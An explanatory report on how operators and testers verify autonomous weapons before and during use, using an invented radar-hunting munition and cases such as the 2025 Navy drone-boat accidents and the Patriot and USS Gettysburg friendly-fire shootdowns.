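# Verifying autonomous weapons: what operators can check and what testing can show before deployment

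## What has to be verified, and who does the verifying

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Selecting means choosing a particular object or group of objects to attack, and engaging means using force against it. The operator activates the weapon and, where the design allows, supervises it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, chiefly missiles that home on radars and systems that shoot down incoming missiles, but cheap drones and machine learning now make many more of them possible. Because no person approves each attack, people need good grounds for trusting the weapon before they launch it. Verification usually means establishing those grounds, though engineers use the word more narrowly, and lawyers and diplomats use it for other things.

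### Three kinds of weapon

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard view" and find that the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch, and many states and scholars use much the same wording. The definition depends on the part a person plays in choosing targets and, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out, hardly at all on the weapon's technical sophistication.

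A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With the American Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, the gunner locks the missile's seeker onto a particular tank, fires and takes cover, and the missile steers itself the rest of the way. The operator may also select a specific group of targets, such as one formation of tanks. Selecting a type of target is not enough, so a weapon sent to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

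An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but is designed so that an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on many warships, works this way in its automatic mode. It detects incoming missiles, computes which of them threaten the ship and opens fire, and a sailor at a console can halt it. Other autonomous weapons operate without this supervision. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it detects a radar's emissions, then dives on the source. People in the field often describe supervised weapons as "human on the loop", weapons like Harpy as "human out of the loop", and weapons that engage only targets a person has selected as "human in the loop".

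A weapon's class can depend on how its crew uses it. The Department of Defense classes missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. Two identical missiles can therefore fall into different classes, and verifying the semi-autonomous one includes checking the crew's procedures.

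Lundgren and Wood also object that a definition based on what a weapon "can" do, read strictly, covers only weapons that work. A munition with a broken target recogniser would then fall outside the rules just when they matter most. They would add the words "if properly functioning", which seems right and matters for verification.

People also disagree about what counts as part of the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover the command software that assigns targets to drones as well as the drones themselves. If software at headquarters picks the target and a simple drone flies to it, testing only the drone misses the most important function. The paper also says that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, but it later says that Russia is already fielding fully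 autonomous systems. To meet the paper's standard, a machine would have to plan its own route, navigate without satellite signals and choose how to strike. The Directive's standard is lower, and Harpy qualifies as an autonomous weapon under it despite doing much less.

### The example munition

The example munition is an invented weapon, a small propeller-driven aircraft that carries a warhead and flies at 120 km/h. The operator assigns it a 10 km by 10 km area, which it searches for mobile air-defence radars for up to 30 minutes. It recognises them by camera and radio receiver and attacks without further approval. At the boundary or the time limit it must abort, which means breaking off any attack, making the warhead safe and coming down inside the area. A radio link carries status reports to the operator and can carry an abort command back, but the enemy may jam the link, and the munition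 continues without it. The operator therefore cannot count on stopping it in time, and in this respect it resembles Harpy rather than Phalanx.

| Function | What the munition must do | How it is made |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and arming | Leave the launcher; keep the warhead safe until well clear of it | Hardware |
| Flight | Stay in the air and follow steering commands | Hardware; hand-written software (autopilot) |
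| Navigation | Compute its position from satellite signals and motion sensors | Hardware; hand-written software |
| Search | Fly a pattern that covers the square | Hand-written software |
| Radio recognition | Match received signals against a library of known radars | Hardware (receiver); hand-written software |
| Camera recognition | Separate air-defence radars from trucks, cranes and everything else in the picture | Hardware (camera); learned from data |
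| Attack rule | Attack only when both recognisers indicate a radar at the same spot | Hand-written software |
| Final tracking | Keep the same radar in the centre of the picture during the dive | Hardware (camera); learned from data |
| Detonation | Set off the warhead on impact and at no other time | Hardware |
| Abort | Break off at the boundary, at 30 minutes or on command | Hardware; hand-written software |
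| Radio link | Send status; receive an abort command | Hardware; hand-written software |
| Self-check | Report its own faults before launch and in flight | Hardware; hand-written software |

The last column matters because the three kinds of part call for different evidence. Hardware wears out and varies from one copy to the next. Hand-written software is the same in every copy, and a reviewer can read the line that compares the clock with 30 minutes. To make a learned function, developers train a program by showing it many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. No line in the resulting function states what a radar looks like. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes this move from hand-crafted rules to training on data in military decision-support software, which sorts information for human planners. The example munition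 uses both approaches. Only two of its twelve functions are learned, but one of them largely determines what gets attacked. The munition does not continue learning in flight.

### What counts as going wrong

The Department of Defense defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations on the battlefield. If the example munition destroys a decoy radar made of plywood with a cheap transmitter inside, that is a failure even if every component worked to specification.

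An unintended engagement is narrower than a failure: it is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may shoot) and the commander's intent allow. For example, it is an unintended engagement if a munition dives on an airport's weather radar that nobody meant to attack, but not if its motor dies over an empty field, though the munition has still failed. Because the definition depends on what commanders and operators intended, a tester can apply it only if someone has recorded that intent beforehand.

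In the same glossary, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and the Department expressly rules out doing this by "never engaging targets". A munition that aborted every flight would cause no unintended engagements, but it would be militarily useless. Testers therefore have to count both wrong attacks and missed radars, and a change that reduces one will often increase the other.

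### Verification, validation, testing and certification

The Directive calls for "rigorous" verification and validation and "realistic" test and evaluation, but its glossary defines none of these terms. Engineers generally use them as follows.

Verification is checking that a system meets its written requirements. Suppose the example munition is required to begin its abort as soon as its navigation system estimates that it is 200 metres from the boundary. At 120 km/h it covers about 33 metres a second, which leaves six seconds to turn. Engineers can read the code, run it through simulated flights, and then fly the munition at a test range and time the turn. If it turns on time in every case they have examined, they have verified the requirement for those cases.

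Validation checks whether a system that meets its requirements does what its users need in real conditions. Here, the users need the munition to stay away from a village just outside the square. An enemy transmitter could send false satellite signals that shift the munition's computed position by 500 metres. The munition would then start its abort when its computed position was 200 metres inside the boundary, as required, but its true position would be 300 metres outside. It would pass verification but fail validation, because the requirement did not account for false signals.

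Test and evaluation supplies much of the evidence for both. Testing means running the system, or a part of it, and recording what happens, while evaluation means judging what the results mean. The United States divides the work into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing is used to find faults and check specifications while engineers can still change the design. In operational testing, ordinary military users operate the weapon in conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange.

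Certification is a responsible authority's formal statement that the evidence is good enough for a stated use. It adds no evidence and covers only that use. A certificate for using the example munition in open desert does not cover using it in a port full of cranes.

In the United States, several offices divide this work. Under the Directive, the military services carry out the verification, the validation and both kinds of testing, and must certify that operators have had the right training. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the standards for developmental testing, safety certification and reliability assessment, and evaluates the developmental tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office sits outside the services, oversees the standards for realistic testing, approves the test plans of the largest programmes and evaluates whether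 weapons under the office's oversight have met the standards. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on testing the AI parts. Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. The service that wants the weapon therefore produces most of the evidence for it, and the Director's office is the main outside check on operational testing.

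That check may be getting weaker. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the Director's funding by two-thirds, while a Senate committee's draft law would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered a quick update of the Directive. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask what would offset the risks if the new version compressed testing and verification.

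NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned one official on each of ten Pentagon AI projects, out of more than 300. Six officials reported that their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample is small and mixes weapons with other tools, and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the three officials' uncertainty about monitoring is still not reassuring.

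### Two other meanings of "verify"

In law, verification is a duty that falls on people. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. This duty concerns one target at one moment, whereas engineering verification concerns a type of weapon across all its uses, and success in one does not ensure success in the other. The example munition might recognise radars perfectly and still attack one that stands in a museum yard. However, when the operator launches the munition, nobody has yet seen the radar it will attack, so the operator's judgment that the attack will be lawful depends heavily on what engineers have shown about the recogniser.

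Diplomats use "verification" to mean checking that a state keeps a treaty, as when inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency account for a country's nuclear material. This would be difficult with autonomous weapons, because whether a drone waits for a human's approval can depend on a few lines of software, which an inspector cannot see from outside and the owner can change after the inspection. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that they still had no agreed definition. Lundgren and Wood record that the UN expert group has since settled on one for lethal systems, close to the American wording. Inspectors would still need a way to identify the weapons that meet it.

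### The operator's position

An operator about to launch the example munition needs all twelve functions to work. If each one worked 99 times in 100, and failures were independent, all twelve would work together only about 89 times in 100. Independence is doubtful, since a single jammer can disrupt navigation, radio recognition and the link at once. Some failures are also more serious than others, since a failed motor wastes a munition but a failed abort function can kill people in the next village. The operator can test very few of the twelve functions before launch. There is no enemy radar at the launch site to show to the camera, the abort at the boundary happens only in flight, and fully testing the warhead destroys the weapon. For nearly all the functions the operator can't test, they depend on evidence that other people gathered months or years earlier, in other places and on other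 copies of the munition.

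## What an operator can check before use

Suppose the operator of the example munition has ten minutes before launch, a checklist and a tablet that plugs into the munition. They can learn a good deal about this copy, such as whether it has visible damage, whether its electronics respond and whether it carries the right software and mission data, but much less about whether the design works.

### The check, step by step

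The operator begins with a physical inspection. They look for cracks in the wings and propeller, dirt on the camera lens, a bent antenna and an expired storage date, and they make sure that the safety pin is in the warhead. This covers the visible parts of the flight hardware, camera and radio receiver. For arming and detonation, the operator can check little more than the pin and the date, because the working parts are sealed inside.

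Next the operator switches the munition on and starts the built-in test, an automatic check for faults. The munition's computer moves each control surface and reads back its position. It checks that the motion sensors register no rotation while the munition lies still, feeds a known signal into the receiver, takes a picture, and tests the firing circuit with a current too weak to set it off. The test covers flight, navigation, both recognisers, final tracking, abort, the link and detonation, but it checks only the electronics behind them. A camera that takes a sharp picture passes even if the recogniser would mistake other objects in the picture for a radar.

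A built-in test's coverage is the share of possible faults it would detect. Engineers estimate it by listing the ways each part can fail and working out which would change a reading, or by introducing faults on purpose and counting how many the test reports. Both methods leave out faults that nobody thought of, so the true coverage may be lower than the stated figure. The self-check is also one of the munition's twelve functions, and it can fail in a way that makes it wrongly report a pass.

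The operator then compares the software version on the tablet with the approved one. A well-designed system also displays a checksum, a short number computed from the whole program, which almost any change to the program would alter. This check covers the two learned functions and all the hand-written software, including the search pattern, the attack rule and the abort. But it shows only that the munition carries the program that testers examined, which may have performed poorly in their tests.

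That happened with the AARGM, an American radar-homing missile that closely resembles the example munition. In June 2016, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) withdrew its approval of the test plan for a software upgrade. The missile's reliability had fallen below the requirement, and repeated revisions had caused "serious concern over software stability". The Navy finished testing the upgrade in March 2017 and fielded it that July. DOT&E's *AGM-88E Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM) Program* reports some improvements from the upgrade, but also shortfalls in key areas of reliability and accuracy. A crew that checked the version that summer could have correctly confirmed that the upgrade was installed, even though it had known shortfalls.

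Next, the operator can check the mission data, which are the corners of the square, the 30-minute limit and the library of radar signals. Navigation, search, radio recognition and abort all depend on them. The operator knows more here than any tester, because only the operator and their commander know which square they mean. A tenth of a degree of latitude is about 11 km, so one wrong digit can move a 10 km square entirely off the intended ground. The munition would then search the wrong square, stay inside the wrong boundary and pass every self-test. A simple safeguard is to have a second person read the coordinates back from the munition and compare them with the written order.

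The operator also checks the mode, the setting that determines which functions are active. The munition might, for example, have a safe mode, in which the warhead cannot arm, a rehearsal mode, in which it flies the search but cannot attack, and an attack mode. The operator can tell from the mode whether the warhead can arm and whether the attack rule can take effect. However, the tablet may display the mode that someone last commanded, which can differ from the mode the munition is in.

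Last, the operator requests a status report by radio and sends a test version of the abort command, which the munition acknowledges without acting on it. This tests the radio link and the first step of an abort, but only at a distance of perhaps 100 metres and without jamming. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so at 10 km it will be 10,000 times weaker than at 100 metres.

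By now the operator has some evidence about each of the twelve functions. For camera recognition, the evidence is only that the camera works and the right file is on board.

### What a passed self-test is worth

The arithmetic shows how uneven this evidence is. Suppose that 5 per cent of munitions have a hardware fault when they come out of the box, and that the built-in test detects 95 per cent of such faults and never raises a false alarm. Of 10,000 munitions, 500 are faulty. The test flags 475 of them and misses 25, while all 9,500 sound munitions pass. The chance that a munition which has passed is still faulty is therefore

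25 / (25 + 9,500) ≈ 0.26 per cent.

Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that the recogniser is unsuited to the local scene, for instance because nobody trained it on pictures of harbour cranes. The munition is equally likely to pass the self-test whether or not the recogniser suits the scene, so a pass leaves this chance at 5 per cent. If the two problems are independent, a pass lowers the chance of having at least one of them from 9.75 per cent to about 5.2 per cent, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the recogniser.

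The two risks also differ when an operator launches many munitions. Among twenty that have passed, the operator should expect about 0.05 hardware faults, and a fault in one is little evidence of faults in the others. But all twenty use the same recogniser, so if it is unsuited to the place, the problem affects them all.

These figures are invented, and the 0.26 per cent depends heavily on the coverage. If the test detects only 70 per cent of hardware faults, the chance of a fault after a pass is about 1.6 per cent. Repeating the test does not help if it cannot detect the kind of fault it missed. If the test also flags 5 per cent of sound munitions, half of the munitions it flags will be sound, and a crew in a hurry may start launching flagged munitions anyway.

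A pass also applies only to the moment of the test. In an early round of operational testing, the Navy flew AARGMs in captive carry, with the missile switched on but attached to the aircraft. According to DOT&E, six missiles failed in 48.1 hours of operation, when the Navy had completed only 12 per cent of the 100 planned flights. The Navy withdrew the missile from the test to find and correct the faults. If the example munition failed at the same rate, about one failure every eight hours, about 6 per cent of the munitions that were sound at launch would fail during a 30-minute flight, far more than the 0.26 per cent that were already faulty. The AARGM was immature at the time, and six failures give only a rough rate, but they show why a good self-test on the ground cannot establish even that the hardware will work throughout the flight.

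### Why the rest stays unconfirmed

The operator could hold a photograph of an enemy radar in front of the camera, since there is no real one at the launch site, but success would show only that the munition recognises that photograph at that distance and in that light. The operator can also set the clock forward to 30 minutes on the ground and see whether the software orders an abort. This is worth doing, but it doesn't test whether the munition can carry out the order. For a full test, the munition would have to be diving on a target with a live warhead when its time ran out, then break off, make the warhead safe and come down inside the area.

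The example munition destroys itself when fired, so an operator can't test-fire it the way a soldier can fire a few rounds from a rifle before a patrol. Firing another munition from the same crate helps to find faults that all the copies share, such as a coding error, but reveals almost nothing about a fault in one copy, such as a cracked joint.

Such firings are also scarce. The AARGM's longer-range successor has had at least five publicly known firings since July 2021, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and Northrop Grumman Conduct New AARGM-ER Live-Fire Test* (2026). DOT&E's *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile* reports that the Navy planned three test events with that missile for the 2025 financial year, but completed one and delayed the others until it had dealt with problems found in testing. The Navy also expected to declare the missile ready for its first units before formal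 operational testing began, so those crews would have less evidence to rely on than later ones.

Learned functions are hard to inspect because they have no readable rule, only a file that may hold millions of numbers. If one recogniser had been trained on correctly labelled pictures and another on pictures with half the labels wrong, an inspector could not tell which was which by reading the two files.

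Some faults appear only when functions interact. Suppose the example munition's radio link sends a status report every few seconds, and each transmission drowns out the faint radar signals its receiver must detect. The built-in test passes both the transmitter and the receiver because it checks them one at a time. Twelve functions form 66 pairs, and a ten-minute ground check runs both functions at once for very few of those pairs.

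The tablet can display only what the munition's own sensors and software supply. If false satellite signals have shifted the computed position, the tablet's map shows the shifted position without a warning. To catch the error, the operator needs to compare that position with a reference outside the munition, such as a surveyed marker at the launch site, which is possible only before launch.

### The drone-boat trials of 2025

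Three US Navy trials of uncrewed speedboats in 2025 went wrong in ways that checking each boat's hardware would probably not have predicted. The Navy wants to operate the boats in swarms.

In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Lattice, autonomy software made by the American company Anduril. The boats rejected the crews' commands and automatically idled, which left them adrift and a hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Military personnel worked overnight until 9 a.m. to tow them to shore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes this account from Shelby Holliday and colleagues in the Wall Street Journal. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same reporting, puts the number of idled boats at more than a dozen.

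In a routine follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety violations and of "misguidances" by Anduril. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Idling is a reasonable response to a confusing command when a boat is in open water, but much less reasonable when it is among other vessels. An aircraft such as the example munition cannot idle at all.

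The second accident, which lasted three minutes, was more dangerous. On 23 June, support vessels were towing several boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (Isegoria, 2026) reproduces Katrina Manson's account of the day from her book *Project Maven*. The crews had set the engines to neutral and believed that the autonomy software was off, as it was supposed to be until the boats were well out to sea. But autonomy mode was on in one boat, which used software from the defence contractor L3Harris. In that mode the boat had to stay 80 metres away from every other object, which it could not do while under tow. It sped off, repeatedly changing speed and swinging from side to side in front of the towboat, until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Then, for reasons that remain unclear, it turned back and came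 towards him at speed. Another captain steered his own vessel between them, and a third crew pulled the man out of the water.

The Navy's first explanation, which a spokesperson gave to DefenseScoop for *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, was "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". According to Manson, investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent the boat a message that disabled the safety lock keeping it out of autonomy mode. Disabling the lock would not by itself start autonomy mode, so something else probably went wrong as well. In August 2025, Reuters cited an anonymous person with direct knowledge who blamed both human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boat's onboard systems and the external autonomy software.

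The stand-off rule may have worked as its designers intended. Keeping 80 metres from everything is a sensible way to avoid collisions at sea, but a boat on a short towline cannot keep that distance. Tests of the rule in open water and of the towline in harbour could both have succeeded without revealing the danger.

In July, during another test off California, a boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix what they took to be a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it on the starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the stalled boat by its appearance as a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the other as a GARC, made by BlackSea Technologies, the same type that Manson says was under tow in June. The GARC seemed to continue on its course afterwards. The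 officials already knew that the Corsair had a fault, but no self-test on it could have warned them of the danger from the GARC, which was still moving at high speed. Reuters's source gave the same mixture of causes for this collision as for the capsizing.

The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment to Reuters. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to two people familiar with the matter. L3Harris told Reuters it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. It later said the operator who caused the June accident did not work for the company. Even if that is true, a design is poor if one mistaken message from the dock can remove the safety lock.

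Anduril replied at greater length because journalists had reported other failures too. In November 2025, Reuters reported that two of the company's Altius drones, which can carry munitions, had crashed in Air Force tests that month. Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, adds that one fell 2.4 km out of control, the other spiralled down, and a Ghost X (a small uncrewed helicopter) crashed during Army training in Germany in January. The Daily Upside also lists an engine damaged before an uncrewed fighter's planned test flight and an interceptor drone crash in Oregon that started a 22-acre fire.

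"We do fail … a lot", Anduril wrote. It argued that reporters had picked a few setbacks from the thousands of tests it runs each year, and that large trials are the right place for faults to surface. It wrote that engineers had fixed the software fault that idled the boats and that testing had resumed. It also described how routine checks at another site, before one Altius demonstration, revealed a software problem that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. The company paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone two days later.

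Anduril is right that a developer who never sees a failure is probably not testing hard enough, and it is hard to judge how often a drone fails from a handful of crashes without knowing the number of flights. But the company also argued that an "85 percent solution" today is better than a perfect one that comes too late. A crew can work with such a solution if they know which 15 percent is missing. The four sailors complained partly that the company's representatives had misguided them, a problem that more testing does not fix.

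### What displays, logs and explanations can add

After the June accident, engineers made the boats display their mode prominently and added a physical button to block accidental commands. The button is probably more valuable, because the display helps only if someone is looking at it. With the button, a mistaken message alone can no longer start the autonomy software.

The Department of Defense Directive already requires something like the display. The interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. According to the Directive, one way to make the interface understandable is to indicate clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The senior officials who approve a weapon for fielding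 must verify that it meets these requirements, but they have a lot of room for judgment because the Directive sets no numerical threshold, such as how often trained operators must read the mode correctly. The Directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it probably did not apply to the boats in these trials.

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes how an interface should let people monitor the system's status (observability), understand how it behaves (predictability) and influence it (directability). The towboat captain in June lacked all three. He had no warning that the autonomy was on, he could hardly have foreseen what the 80-metre rule would do to a boat on a towline, and he had no way to take control. A better display would have shown him that the autonomy was on, but he would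 still have been tied to the boat.

Puscas also warns against treating "readily understandable" as "simple". Many specialists in how people work with complex machines think that a simple display hides complexity rather than reducing it. A single green READY light on the example munition would be easy to read, but it would look the same over a port full of cranes as over the desert for which the munition was approved. A less misleading display would list what nobody has checked, for example "camera recognition: not tested in this area".

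Operators also need to learn what a weapon does and where it is weakest before they use it, but one expert told Puscas that engineers tend to highlight where a system works best and find it hard to be open about its weaknesses. Research on partly automated cars shows that drivers can crash when they think the car is handling more of the driving than it is. In June the crews made the opposite mistake, thinking that the boat was doing nothing.

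Logs, the records that a system keeps of its commands and readings, are most useful after something has gone wrong, because investigators can use them to trace who sent which command and when. They can also help before launch. For example, a log of earlier self-tests might show that a motion sensor has drifted a little further each month while staying within its limits, which a single passed test would not reveal. The Directive requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. With a single-use munition, however, the explosion destroys the log of the attack unless the munition has already transmitted it.

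Explanations are supposed to help operators check the learned functions. One popular method, LIME, changes parts of an input slightly, measures how the output changes, and lists how much each feature contributed to the answer. An operator or a specialist could run the example munition's recogniser on recent photographs of the search area and apply a method like this to the results. If it showed that the recogniser had labelled a crane as a radar because of its lattice boom, that would be a strong reason not to launch.

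The photographs would provide much of the evidence even without the explanations. Suppose that an unsuited recogniser mistakes one local crane in ten for a radar and a suited one never does. An unsuited recogniser would then classify 20 independent pictures of cranes correctly about 12 per cent of the time, so 20 correct answers would cut the 5 per cent chance that a recogniser is unsuited to about 0.6 per cent. The self-test could not change that chance. But the pictures would have to resemble what the munition's camera will see in flight, and pictures of cranes would not measure how often the recogniser misses real radars.

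Puscas notes that the explanation tool LIME is sometimes unreliable and that mostly only machine-learning experts can follow such tools. An explanation can also persuade people to trust an answer they should have checked further, or reinforce a wrong idea about how the system works. But studies have found that people perform better, and take over control better, when a system gives them information about its uncertainty.

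Puscas discusses and criticises an option that this finding might seem to support, a display that reads "87% probability" that an object is a legitimate target. The operator still has to decide whether 87 per cent is enough, and what the other 13 per cent might be. The number also comes from the same recogniser as the identification, and that recogniser may be unsuited to the place, so both can be wrong for the same reason. A more basic drawback with the example munition is that its camera first sees the object some minutes after launch. The operator can then read the number only if the radio link still works, and can act on it only if an abort command gets through in time.

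## What an operator can notice while the weapon is running

After launch, the operator can no longer inspect the weapon but may still be able to stop it. To do so, they need to know what it should be doing, see a sign that it is doing something else, and have enough time to act and a stop command that works.

Suppose the example munition mistakes an airport's weather radar for an enemy radar from 600 metres away. At 33 metres a second, it will hit the radar in about 18 seconds. If it sends a status report every five seconds, the operator may have only 13 seconds left when they learn of the attack. If they then take eight seconds to understand the report and two to send the abort command, the munition has three seconds, or about 100 metres, to turn away.

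Even then, the operator has to recognise the mistake. An operator who does not know that the square contains an airport has no reason to object. A report that contains only the words "target confirmed" and a pair of coordinates looks much the same for the weather radar as for the right target. If the enemy is jamming the link, the abort command may never reach the weapon.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) treats control as both prediction and correction. Operators who can predict where a system will fail can avoid using it there, but they also need to be able to correct it because they will not predict every failure.

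### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system of radars and interceptor missiles. Its crews in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which, like the AARGM, home in on radars.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the first shootdown. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Tornado jet returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait. Patriot's computer identifies hostile missiles partly by how they fly. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide and were so broad that the descending jet met them. The board of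 inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator. The board found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

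However, a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may be killed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures. The crew also had little to check the symbol against. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery. They also lacked the codes for one form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

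The battery's equipment for the other, encrypted form of IFF was working, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Ground crew had tested it successfully before the engines started, yet the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the flight. Some power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning, and the aircrew did not know they needed to use the procedure for flying with a broken IFF.

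Patriot classified the second aircraft, an American F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another US fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but found that its operating methods were poorly suited to the war. The system worked largely automatically, as it would need to under a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days it engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If a system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms in that war alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. A crew needs to know this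 share to judge how far to trust an alarm, and it depends on the number of friendly aircraft flying as well as the quality of the software.

The Board also estimated that the 60 or so batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. Two wrong engagements in two million observations would be an error rate of one in a million. Testers would be very unlikely to discover an error that rare before deployment.

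The British inquiry recommended closer co-ordination between airspace planners and the people who run operations. The commander who reviewed it added that every aircraft should exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should work for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted better IFF, safe return corridors for aircraft, better sharing of information between air-defence systems, and more operator control over Patriot, supported by new software, displays and training. More operator control would have done little for the Tornado without the other changes. The Patriot crew already controlled the launch, but they had almost no information other than the computer's classification.

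### Crews who misjudge the system

Operators can also reject a system's output when it is correct. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, while sailors reported that it was descending towards them.

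More scepticism about the computer might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped on the Vincennes, where the crew misread their displays. Crews therefore need some way to check whether the computer is right in a particular case, because telling them to trust it more, or to trust it less, doesn't solve the problem.

In December 2025 the US Navy published an inquiry into an accident in which a ship's crew wrongly believed that their equipment was working. A year earlier, the cruiser USS Gettysburg had fired two missiles at two Super Hornet fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed the first jet after its crew ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

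The ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF system was not working and that the sailors on watch did not know this. Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the cruiser also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. A missing IFF reply is some evidence that an aircraft is hostile if the system is working. But replies from friendly aircraft are also missing when the system is broken, and the crew cannot tell that this is the reason unless the display shows the failure.

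The people who could have stopped the ship also did not do so in time. According to Air Force Times, a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the officer supervising the battle gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. TWZ adds that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The ship had already fired both missiles by then, but the delay could have led to the loss of the third jet.

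The inquiry found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose, and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training, too little challenge from the captain's team and poor cohesion in the strike group. The release leaves out the IFF failure, which is a serious omission because a Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF software problem affected other ships too. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

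Friendly fire has continued in 2026, but published accounts contain little about automated defences. CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defences for shooting down three American fighters in March and announced an investigation, but there seems to be no public report of it (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believe at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. On 4 December, an American F-16 pilot had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

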